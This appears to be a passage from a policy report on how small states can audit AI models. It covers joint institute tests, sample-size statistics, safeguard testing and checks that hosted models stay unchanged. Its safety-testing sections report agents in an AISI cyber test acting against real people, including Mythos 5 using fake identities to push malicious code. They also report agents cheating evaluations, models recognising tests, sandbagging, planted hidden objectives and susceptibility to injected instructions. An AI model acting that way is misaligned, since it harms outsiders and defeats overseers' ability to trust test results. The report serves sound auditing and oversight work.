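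The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three joint tests. In the first, in October and November 2024, the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks. The network says the teams recorded settings such as the randomness and maximum length of answers, then discussed how these affected the results. Two institutes can get different scores for the same model on the same questions if they choose different settings.

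#### Ten languages

In their next and more ambitious test, published in 2025, the members examined the safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). They used 699 English prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and translated most of them into the other languages. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia each repeated the tests in one language on a different set-up. A third AI model judged the answers, and people at the participating institutes checked its judgments.

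Safeguards usually worked somewhat less well outside English, though on average people judged 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. But on jailbreaks, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on one type of harm. A Kenyan ministry that chose between them on their English scores could have picked the one with much weaker safeguards in Kiswahili.

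More than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from differences in the model's answers rather than disagreement among the human judges. The automated judge was also unreliable. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, often because it accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help.

National law also changed what counted as a correct answer. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there.

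#### AI agents

The July 2025 test covered AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) credits 70 people from nine members, none of them the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity. France and South Korea ran variations of their own. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

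Neither Kenya nor Canada had a documented part in running the models. Adan and colleagues therefore attribute the division of work to how the network organises its tests, rather than simply to Kenya's poverty, but acknowledge that either country may have chosen its role.

A government can learn a lot about testing from these exercises but can't use them to choose a model. The two later reports don't show which results belong to which model, and the language results come from a single run. The network aimed to improve methods. Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025.

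Since then, the network has concentrated on guidance. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed the guide on automated tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide covers choosing and running existing tests well, but it leaves out attacks on safeguards, AI agents, how to build new tests and how to interpret results. A small state that needs a test in its own language will therefore need other guidance. French advice published alongside the guide may be more useful to a poorly funded institute. The advice is to decide which decision the test will inform, start with a light test, and go deeper only if that test finds a signal.

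### What a small state has to test itself

A model's ability to find flaws in widely used software doesn't depend much on who is using it, so one good hacking test can serve many countries. The same goes for most work on biological weapons, for inspections of a model's weights, and for checks on whether the developer follows its own safety rules. These parts of an audit also cost the most and need the most access. A small state should use other auditors' results for them whenever it can, provided the audit covered the version it uses.

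A government can't rely on foreign institutes for results about its own languages, laws and services. The joint tests show that safeguards that hold in one language can fail in another, and no foreign institute will check whether a model knows this year's rules on widows' pensions. This work is much cheaper, since the pensions ministry's trial on old letters needs only an ordinary account. A small central team could write the code once and share it with every ministry.

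A small state can answer some questions by building on a foreign auditor's work. If the auditor finds that a model's filters block fraud requests in English, the state can spend a week trying the same requests in its own language. This takes far less work than designing a safeguard test from scratch.

### The gap between richer and poorer countries

Poorer countries can find even the cheaper half of this work difficult. Dias interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, and many named a lack of computing power as a major obstacle. Renting chips from Google's cloud costs between about $500 and $64,000 a month. Skilled people often emigrate for better pay. Internet access is also a problem, as only 38% of Africans had a stable connection in 2024.

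Poorer countries also have little say in the rules. Dias cites a 2024 United Nations survey of seven major AI governance efforts outside the UN, which found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. Kenya is the only developing country in the testing network, although India and China also have AI safety bodies.

Some governments hesitate to demand audits. The EU's rules have drawn threats of tariffs, and Dias argues that most developing economies could not withstand similar pressure, especially if they depend on foreign aid. These countries would be safer making demands through purchase contracts or jointly with their neighbours.

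Dias suggests that countries which can't test models thoroughly start with organisational practices and professional standards. That works well for a ministry's own conduct, such as whether a clerk reads each letter before signing it, but less well for a foreign developer, whose practices are harder to inspect than its model's answers. Outside money could help, and the UN is setting up a Global Fund for AI, but short grants won't produce a lasting audit body. All twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied depended on temporary resources.

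### Recognising each other's audits

If states agreed to accept one another's audits, a developer would not have to host thirty teams asking the same questions, and the few qualified evaluators would not have to repeat each other's work. A small state that joined would also have a better claim to see the full findings than if it were just reading the published summary.

If several states rely on a single audit, they all miss any flaw it misses. Suppose an audit has a one-in-ten chance of missing a serious flaw. If ten states rely on it, the chance that all ten miss the flaw is still one in ten, so ten approvals give no more assurance than one. If a second, equally reliable team audits the model with different tools and methods, and its errors are independent of the first team's, the chance that both miss the flaw falls to one in a hundred. Real teams share benchmarks, software and habits,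 so the improvement would be smaller, but most of the gain from adding audits comes from the second one. Two or three separate audits would probably be enough, and ten would be wasteful.

In the ten-language test, the institutes found the automated judge's errors in Japanese and Telugu because people in each country read the answers. If the other institutes had copied Singapore's automated scores, they would have missed those errors. Widespread use of Inspect creates a similar risk, since a fault in the tool could produce the same wrong result in London, Paris and Tokyo.

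States should therefore share evidence, but each should reach its own verdict. An agreement could require the lead auditor to hand over its methods and raw results, and let every partner rerun a sample. Adan and colleagues also propose that each participant in a joint test lead at least one part of it, including the scoring, and get direct access to the model. Kenya could then run its own fraud tasks, and Singapore could check Kenya's work.

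## Running the tests and judging the results

To reach its own verdict, a state has to judge other people's test results and run a few tests of its own. It works best for the auditor to set the failure criteria first, then get the best performance out of the model, test its dangerous capabilities, test its safeguards, watch how it behaves over long tasks, and finally test it on the state's own services and languages. Earlier steps affect how to interpret later ones. For example, a low hacking score is not reassuring if poor prompting held the model back.

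### Setting the failure criteria

The pensions ministry should set its acceptable error rate before it tests the model, or it will be tempted to choose a limit that the model has already met. If it would sign the contract whatever the error rate, it does not need to run the test.

The limit for each type of error should depend on the harm it does. The ministry might accept clumsy sentences in 5% of drafts but insist on fewer than 1% with a wrong entitlement, because a clerk can fix a clumsy sentence in a minute, while a wrong figure can cost a widow a month's income. The ministry also needs a rule for unclear results, because otherwise whoever wants the contract will read them as a pass.

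Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked. The AI Security Institute summarises advice from Canada's AI safety institute, which recommends being open about a test's purpose and method. The ministry could therefore publish its error limits while keeping its test letters secret.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose the ministry tests a model on 300 letters and finds no wrong entitlements. The true error rate may still be above zero, because the ministry may have been lucky with its 300 letters. If the true rate is p and the letters are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no errors in n letters is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

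(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. The 300 clean letters therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

Testing gets expensive when a failure has to be very rare. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) put the cost of one full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network at about £65. The table uses that price.

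| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Cost at £65 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | £1,950 |
| 300 | about 1% | £19,500 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | £195,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | £1.95 million |

A model can draft a letter for far less than £65, but somebody has to check the draft. Checking 30,000 letters at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three clerks.

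A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n. With one wrong entitlement in 300 letters, the true error rate could be as high as 1.6%, so a ministry that wanted a rate below 1% would have to test more letters. It should decide beforehand how many more, or it could keep testing until the results happened to look good.

The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If an automated judge misses one bad letter in five, the ministry can conclude from 300 letters with no detected failures only that the failure rate is below about 1.25%. Running 30 letters ten times each does not give 300 independent results, because a model that handles a letter well once will probably do so again.

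Rare cases need their own sample. If 2% of the ministry's letters are about widows' pensions, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten. Even if all ten drafts are clean and the overall result looks excellent, the error rate for widows' pensions could still be as high as about a quarter. To show that it is below 1%, the ministry would need clean drafts for 300 letters on that subject.

Even 30,000 test runs without a failure are weak evidence of how a model will perform in real use if the tests differ from that use. Last year's letters don't test whether it can handle this year's rules, and tidy files don't test whether it can handle forty pages of badly scanned notes pasted in by a clerk. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and more runs of the same kind won't fix that.

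### Getting the model's best performance

*Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's running list of findings, reports that raising the limit on an agent's computing changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. An auditor should therefore repeat a hacking test with several computing limits. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, the auditor should report it as a lower bound on the agent's ability.

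Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent that finds the answer in a badly protected file hasn't shown that it can break into a network. Auditors have to read the record of what the agent did, at least for a sample of runs and for every surprising success.

In the pensions ministry's own test, a model's peak performance matters less than its performance with the instructions clerks will actually use. But if the ministry is comparing two suppliers, it should put equal effort into adapting its instructions to each model. Otherwise it may choose the model its engineers already knew.

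### Testing dangerous capabilities: Kimi K3

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a good example of a fast capability test. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British AISI and the American CAISI published their results on 23 July.

The institutes first used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker take over the target. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of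 the 41 flaws.

The institutes also used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest models had managed six or seven out of ten.

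These samples are small. By the 3/n rule, no successes in 41 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, and that limit applies only to flaws in one browser engine. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a rate from under 1% to about 45%. The average number of steps is more informative because every attempt contributes to it, including failures.

AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards when comparing them with Kimi K3, so the scores don't reflect what an ordinary customer gets. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses, so a government shouldn't assume that a model "significantly below" the frontier is safer.

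AISI and CAISI acknowledge other limits to the results. Moonshot's hosting arrangements restricted the tests they could run, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The successful attempt shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, poorly defended network, like those in many town halls, once someone has given it a way in.

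Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* (2026). Anyone can now train the model further, so it could probably score higher than it did in July. The AI Security Institute planned to test the released version on the same narrow skills and simulated networks as other open-weight models.

### Testing safeguards

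Determined testers have so far broken the safeguards of nearly every model they have attacked. AISI tested 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. Every model was vulnerable, and the institute identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, roughly one for every 29 attempts. In February 2026 AISI reported an automated technique that produces broadly effective attacks even on the best-defended systems.

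Judging safeguards by how much time, skill and money it takes to get past them is more useful than requiring that they never fail, which would rule out every model. A state could require, for example, that two skilled testers with a week and an ordinary account be unable to get usable help, in any of its official languages, with an attack on a hospital.

The 3/n rule is a poor guide here because attackers don't choose their requests at random. Someone who finds one wording that works can use it a thousand times and share it with others. A week of failed attempts by skilled attackers is therefore more reassuring than a thousand correct refusals of ordinary requests.

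### Testing long tasks: AISI's July incident

In a test of single questions, the worst outcome is usually a bad answer, but an agent that works for hours with tools and an internet connection can act on other people's systems during the test. In December 2025 the British government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but that changed in July 2026.

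AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge inside the simulation. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure their full ability. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

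Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs had been independent, the true rate would probably lie between about 11% and 35%. The uncertainty is larger than that because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Auditors should check whether runs influenced one another whenever agents share an internet connection.

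AISI's own choices contributed to the incident. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. AISI had not told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders, because it had not thought this necessary with models that had been through alignment training. The behaviour began on 25 July, but general security monitoring raised the alarm only on 28 July. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

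These conditions are very different from those in a pensions office, and AISI rightly warns against generalising from a few events. Still, some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions to solve the challenge properly. A ministry that gives an agent a backlog of cases and access to email should find out beforehand what the agent does when it can't solve a case within the rules.

#### Asking the model and watching it

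Testers can't save time by asking a model whether it would do something harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shows why. The researchers recreated the July attack with a simulator that produced realistic responses without accessing the internet. They then edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

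After about four such edits, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the researchers found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in only three models when they asked just whether the maintainer was real. Even so, questioning a model cannot replace observing what it does.

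Short tests can miss such behaviour too. Anthropic added a 24-hour alignment review before it used Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

#### What AISI changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. With support from the NCSC, it tightened control of internet access, added monitoring of tests as they run, and revised how it designs the tests and their environments. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. Its staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, and they check that the agent can solve each task by the intended route.

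AISI also searched about 40,000 old test records for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Such searches can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched roughly 141,000 records and found three cases in which Claude models had got into real outside systems. It then found a fourth in a batch of records that the first search had missed. Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

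All four of those cases came from tests built by the same outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake. A small state with a new testing team could easily make the same mistake, and the victims might be in another country. Such a state should probably leave hacking tests with internet access to institutes that have already learned these lessons. If it does run them, it could start with the Australian government's guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

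### Testing the state's own services and languages

The last tests cover the whole service, not just the model. The pensions ministry's service includes the letter templates, the software that looks up the rules, and the clerk who signs the draft. Singapore's AI Safety Institute recommends testing in realistic environments and measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it.

The clerks are part of the safeguards, so the ministry should test them too. It can put known errors into 100 drafts and count how many the clerks correct before signing. If the model gets 2% of entitlements wrong and the clerks catch half of those errors, 1% of letters go out wrong. Clerks may become less careful as the model improves, so the ministry shouldn't assume they will always catch half.

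Each official language needs its own sample, since safeguards and automated judges can be less reliable outside English. At least two people who know both the language and pension law should mark a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. If the public will use the service directly, the ministry could also run RealityTest, an AISI benchmark in five languages that tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

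### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of records from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

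Models have become much more capable since then. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of its research. By the autumn, Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their re-creation of the July incident because the model recognised the simulation so often that they didn't trust the results.

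Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.1%, and there is a 74% chance that 300 test runs will all be clean. Only the 30 or so runs that the model doesn't recognise are evidence about real use, so the upper bound on its real failure rate should be about 10%, not 1%. The auditor doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises, so the true bound is unknown.

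A good test result can be hard to interpret. Claude Opus 5.5 did not carry out the attack in any of the runs that Järviniemi and colleagues analysed, which looks like a clear improvement on Mythos 5. But its written reasoning contained more signs than Mythos 5's that it suspected an alignment test, and the researchers think this may explain part of the difference. AISI and Anthropic disagree about how much of the improvement is due to better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

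Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Models are not good at telling simulations from reality, so one that attacks a target it believes is simulated could harm real people. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, often on very weak grounds. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, and it means an auditor should give a failed test more weight than a passed one.

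A government that uses a model has an advantage over most testers because it has real work to test with. The pensions ministry can mix old letters whose correct answers it knows into its daily traffic, in the same format and at the same times of day, so the model has little to distinguish them from new ones. This works well for finding ordinary errors, but not for testing how the model responds to requests to attack a hospital.

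### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also underperform on purpose, for instance because a poor score on a dangerous task would get it released. Researchers call this sandbagging. AISI tested ten ways of detecting it in an exercise published in December 2025 and listed in *Updates on AISI's work*. One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team tried to identify which ones.

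The second team couldn't do so reliably. Training the models on correct examples of the task was the best way to recover the hidden abilities, and changing the prompts was much less dependable. But the extra training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. For an auditor who mainly wants to know what a model can do, the higher score after training is the one to use, whether or not the model was hiding anything.

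Ruling out deliberate underperformance requires permission to fine-tune the model, which a state has with open weights but rarely with a hosted model. A customer with an ordinary account therefore can't rule it out. The AISI exercise used models that people had trained to underperform, so it measures how well the detection methods work, not how common the problem is.

### Hidden behaviour that favours someone else

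A state that depends on foreign models must also worry that a model may favour its developer or the developer's home government in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal. It might steer purchases towards one country's companies, describe a border dispute in one country's terms, or write slightly weaker code for certain customers.

A ministry can look for a general bias of this kind with an ordinary account. It writes 1,000 short purchasing cases, each with two competing suppliers, one from the developer's country and one from elsewhere. It runs every case twice, swapping only the suppliers' names and nationalities. An unbiased model should choose the same offer both times. Suppose the model switches offers in 60 cases, and in 45 of those it picks the supplier from the developer's country both times. If there were no bias, a split that uneven would occur well under once in a thousand times.

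This test would not show why the bias exists. It may be an unintended result of the training data, which contain far more about American companies than about Kenyan ones. The cause hardly matters for a purchasing decision, because the ministry can keep the model from choosing suppliers whether or not anyone intended the bias.

#### Experiments with planted objectives

A rare trigger is much harder to find than a general bias, because the tests may never contain it. The best evidence on finding deliberately hidden behaviour comes from experiments in which researchers plant it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated systems that rate its answers, even when this made the answers worse. They also trained it not to reveal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without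 knowing what the aim was.

Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found its planted objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. The test covered only one model and one objective, and the teams knew that they had something to look for. Still, the result suggests that a state with a serious suspicion should ask for the weights and training data.

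A state that uses a hosted American model usually has the same access as the fourth team. With a downloaded Chinese model, it has the weights but normally not the training data, so its access falls between that of the fourth team and that of the successful teams. The data helped the successful teams a good deal, so the weights alone may not be enough.

The developer may not know about hidden behaviour either. AISI's work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that it may be easier than researchers had believed to plant such behaviour by slipping material into a model's training data. Even an honest assurance from the developer is therefore limited evidence that the model has no hidden behaviour.

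#### What government tests of Chinese models found

In its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI reported that the company's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. It also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

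These findings are useful, but they concern behaviour that anyone with an account could observe. They don't show a backdoor, and weak resistance to attack is at least as likely to come from less safety work as from a deliberate plan. Later American tests of Moonshot's models have concentrated on ability. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software, science and mathematics, and the Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking. A government shouldn't read these reports as clearing the models of hidden loyalties.

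CAISI also has an obvious interest in the comparison, since it represents the home government of the rival companies. Its numbers may be sound, but it chose the questions. A state that depends on both countries should give American models the same test and write the questions itself, including some on which the US government has a strong preference.

### Judging a developer's case: METR's October review

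A government usually sees the developer's own argument that a model is safe before it sees anyone else's. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) describes one such argument, a 186-page risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The report covers the period up to 15 July and addresses misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the report.

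The report includes much that a company might prefer to leave out, such as a case of training directly on misaligned behaviour and one of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic deserves credit for this candour, but a government still needs someone to check whether the evidence supports the rating.

METR published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

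The review is a good model for a state's own verdict because it separates the conclusion from the support for it. METR had drawn the same distinction earlier in the year in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finding that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. A poorly supported claim can still be true, but a government that relies on it is trusting the developer's judgement more than its evidence.

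METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But in its study of four developers in early 2026, METR noted that nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted, apart from stated exceptions. A ministry that reads only the public version can't tell which kind of report it has, so it should ask whether an outsider has read the full text and what they concluded from the missing parts.

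METR's reason for agreeing with the rating also limits how long a government can rely on it. If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do enough damage, the rating applies to the models Anthropic had in July and becomes less reliable as models become more capable.

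## Keeping an audit valid when the model changes

Suppose a model passes the pensions ministry's tests. The results apply only to the set-up the ministry tested, in the weeks when it ran the tests. The developer can change a hosted model at any time, and the clerks using it may not notice. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse automatically when one of those conditions fails, which requires someone to notice the failure.

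### What can change and who can see it

A hosted service has several parts, and the developer or cloud company can change most of them separately.

| Part | Typical change | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new version, or more training under the old name | A new version name, if the developer gives one |
| System instructions (text the model receives before every conversation) | New rules on tone, topics or refusals | Its own instructions, but seldom the developer's |
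| Safeguards | A stricter or looser filter | New refusals if the filter is stricter, usually nothing if it is looser |
| Routing | Some requests go to a smaller or less busy model | Usually nothing |
| Tools | A different search engine or document reader | Sometimes different sources or error messages |
| Hardware and settings | Different chips, or weights stored with fewer digits | Usually nothing, except perhaps a change in speed |

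Even changes to hardware and settings, which look the most harmless, can alter a model's output. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits (quantisation) so that it needs less memory and costs less to run. The rounding slightly shifts the probability of each possible next word, so the model occasionally picks a different one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) warns that such changes can unintentionally affect a model's safety or introduce biases. It also notes that a company may send requests to another model simply because the right one is busy.

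Companies that host other developers' models sometimes serve altered versions. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 services from nine companies hosting Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 gave measurably different answers. Some were further from Meta's version than a completely different model would have been. The comparison can't show whether a company was saving money or had got a setting wrong, and different answers aren't necessarily worse. Still, a ministry that relied on an audit of Meta's weights and picked one of these services at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of getting a model that answered measurably differently.

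Developers also change their own models by accident. In August 2025 three faults made the answers of Anthropic's Claude models worse, although the models' names stayed the same. The company explained the faults the next month in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. One fault sent requests to servers configured for a different length of input. It affected less than 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so one clerk could have repeatedly received bad answers while a colleague received none. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, and the company took weeks to find the causes.

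### Release dates and retirement notices

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 by early September, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Even an AAL-1 audit takes between a few weeks and a few months. An auditor who started a three-month audit of Fable 5 in mid-June would have finished in mid-September, when 5.1 was already out. A three-month audit of 5.1 started then would finish in mid-December, five weeks after the release of 5.2. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report had the same problem, because the evidence it judged was already three months old.

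An audit stays useful to customers until the developer retires the snapshot that was audited, and they can usually keep using that snapshot for a while after a new version appears. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. In April 2025, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 Preview from its API. People who use a developer's chat app have less protection. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and restored it for paying users only after they complained.

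Sixty days is probably enough for the ministry to rerun its own letters, but it is too short for an AAL-2 audit, which takes months. The ministry should negotiate a notice period long enough to complete its re-audit, then adjust templates and train clerks. It can also start testing a likely successor when the developer releases it, instead of waiting for the retirement notice.

### Checking that the audited model is still running

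#### Fixed snapshots

The cheapest protection is for the ministry to name a specific snapshot of the model in its contract and in every request. A general name such as "latest" lets the developer move customers to a new version whenever it likes. Naming a snapshot prevents ordinary upgrades from replacing the audited model, but it relies on the developer keeping its promise and provides no way to detect a breach. A snapshot normally fixes the weights but may not fix the filters, routing or chips, so the contract has to cover those separately.

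Asking the model for its name is a poor way to check the promise. Cai and colleagues put identity questions to several open-weight models 500 times each. The models gave at most their family and developer, and they answered questions about their size or precision reliably less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction telling a model that it was Llama, made by Meta, defeated the check in many cases.

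#### A private test set

The ministry can keep a set of letters with known correct answers and rerun them every month or after every update. This measures whether the drafts are still right, which is what the ministry cares about most. But scores vary a little by chance from one test to the next, so with a small test, the ministry can't tell whether the model got worse or the score just fell by chance.

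Suppose the audited version got 95% of drafts right, and the ministry wants to know if a new version has fallen to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the 5% level) and wants an 80% chance of catching a real fall of this size (80% power). The 3/n rule covers a single version with no failures, so it doesn't help here. With *a* and *b* as the two accuracy rates and *m* as their average, the number of prompts needed for each version is:

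n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For 0.95 and 0.90, the top of the fraction is about 1.086 and the bottom is 0.0025, which gives about 435 prompts per version. The next table shows how quickly the number grows for smaller changes. The last column assumes an expert takes ten minutes to mark each draft and marks the drafts from both versions.

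| Fall in correct answers | Prompts per version | Hours of marking |
|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | 141 | 47 |
| 95% to 90% | 435 | 145 |
| 95% to 92% | 1,059 | 353 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,213 | 738 |
| 95% to 94% | 8,158 | 2,719 |

Detecting a decline half as large takes roughly four times as much work. A ministry can therefore check for large declines every month, but probably has to leave one-point declines to an annual test. An increase in serious errors is even harder to detect because those errors are rarer. If the share of letters with a wrong entitlement doubles from 1% to 2%, the ministry needs about 2,320 letters per version to have the same chance of noticing.

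The ministry can save some of this work by giving both versions the same letters and counting only those on which they differ. If 7% of drafts go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the net fall is still five points, but about 280 letters are enough. The saving depends on how often the versions differ, which the ministry won't know beforehand.

If monthly tests at the 5% level were independent, they would have a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. After a first alarm, the ministry could run a second test on fresh letters and call the developer only if that one fails too.

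A provider can defeat a private test set by recognising it. Cai and colleagues describe a company that spots likely audit questions, answers them with the genuine model and gives everyone else a cheaper one. Public benchmarks are the easiest to spot, but a private set also becomes recognisable if the ministry sends the same letters every month. Replacing some of the letters each time and mixing them into daily traffic makes the test much harder to detect.

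#### Comparing outputs from two sources

The ministry can also check for a change without marking anything. Gao and colleagues test whether two collections of answers are likely to have come from the same model. One collection could come from published weights and the other from a hosting company. For a closed model, the ministry can save answers during the audit and compare them with later answers to the same prompts.

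The main test used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each, so about 250 answers from each source. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. If nothing has changed, an old answer should resemble a new answer about as much as it resembles another old one. The program measures the difference like this:

difference = average similarity among old answers + average similarity among new answers − 2 × average similarity between old and new

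It then shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

In simulations, this test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across versions that the researchers had quantised or watermarked (altered so that software can later recognise the text). It detected further training more than half the time, even when the training material was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected nearly all swaps between different models, but only about three-quarters of swaps between some members of the Llama family. It was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Each audit of a commercial service cost less than a dollar.

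Cai and colleagues got worse results with a version of the same test. It detected quantisation less than 20% of the time for the smaller models in their experiments. It was also weaker when a company swapped the model for only some requests, because most answers were still genuine. The two papers' experiments differed, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other, but a ministry shouldn't assume it will get the 77% rate. It could first try the test on a model it has altered itself.

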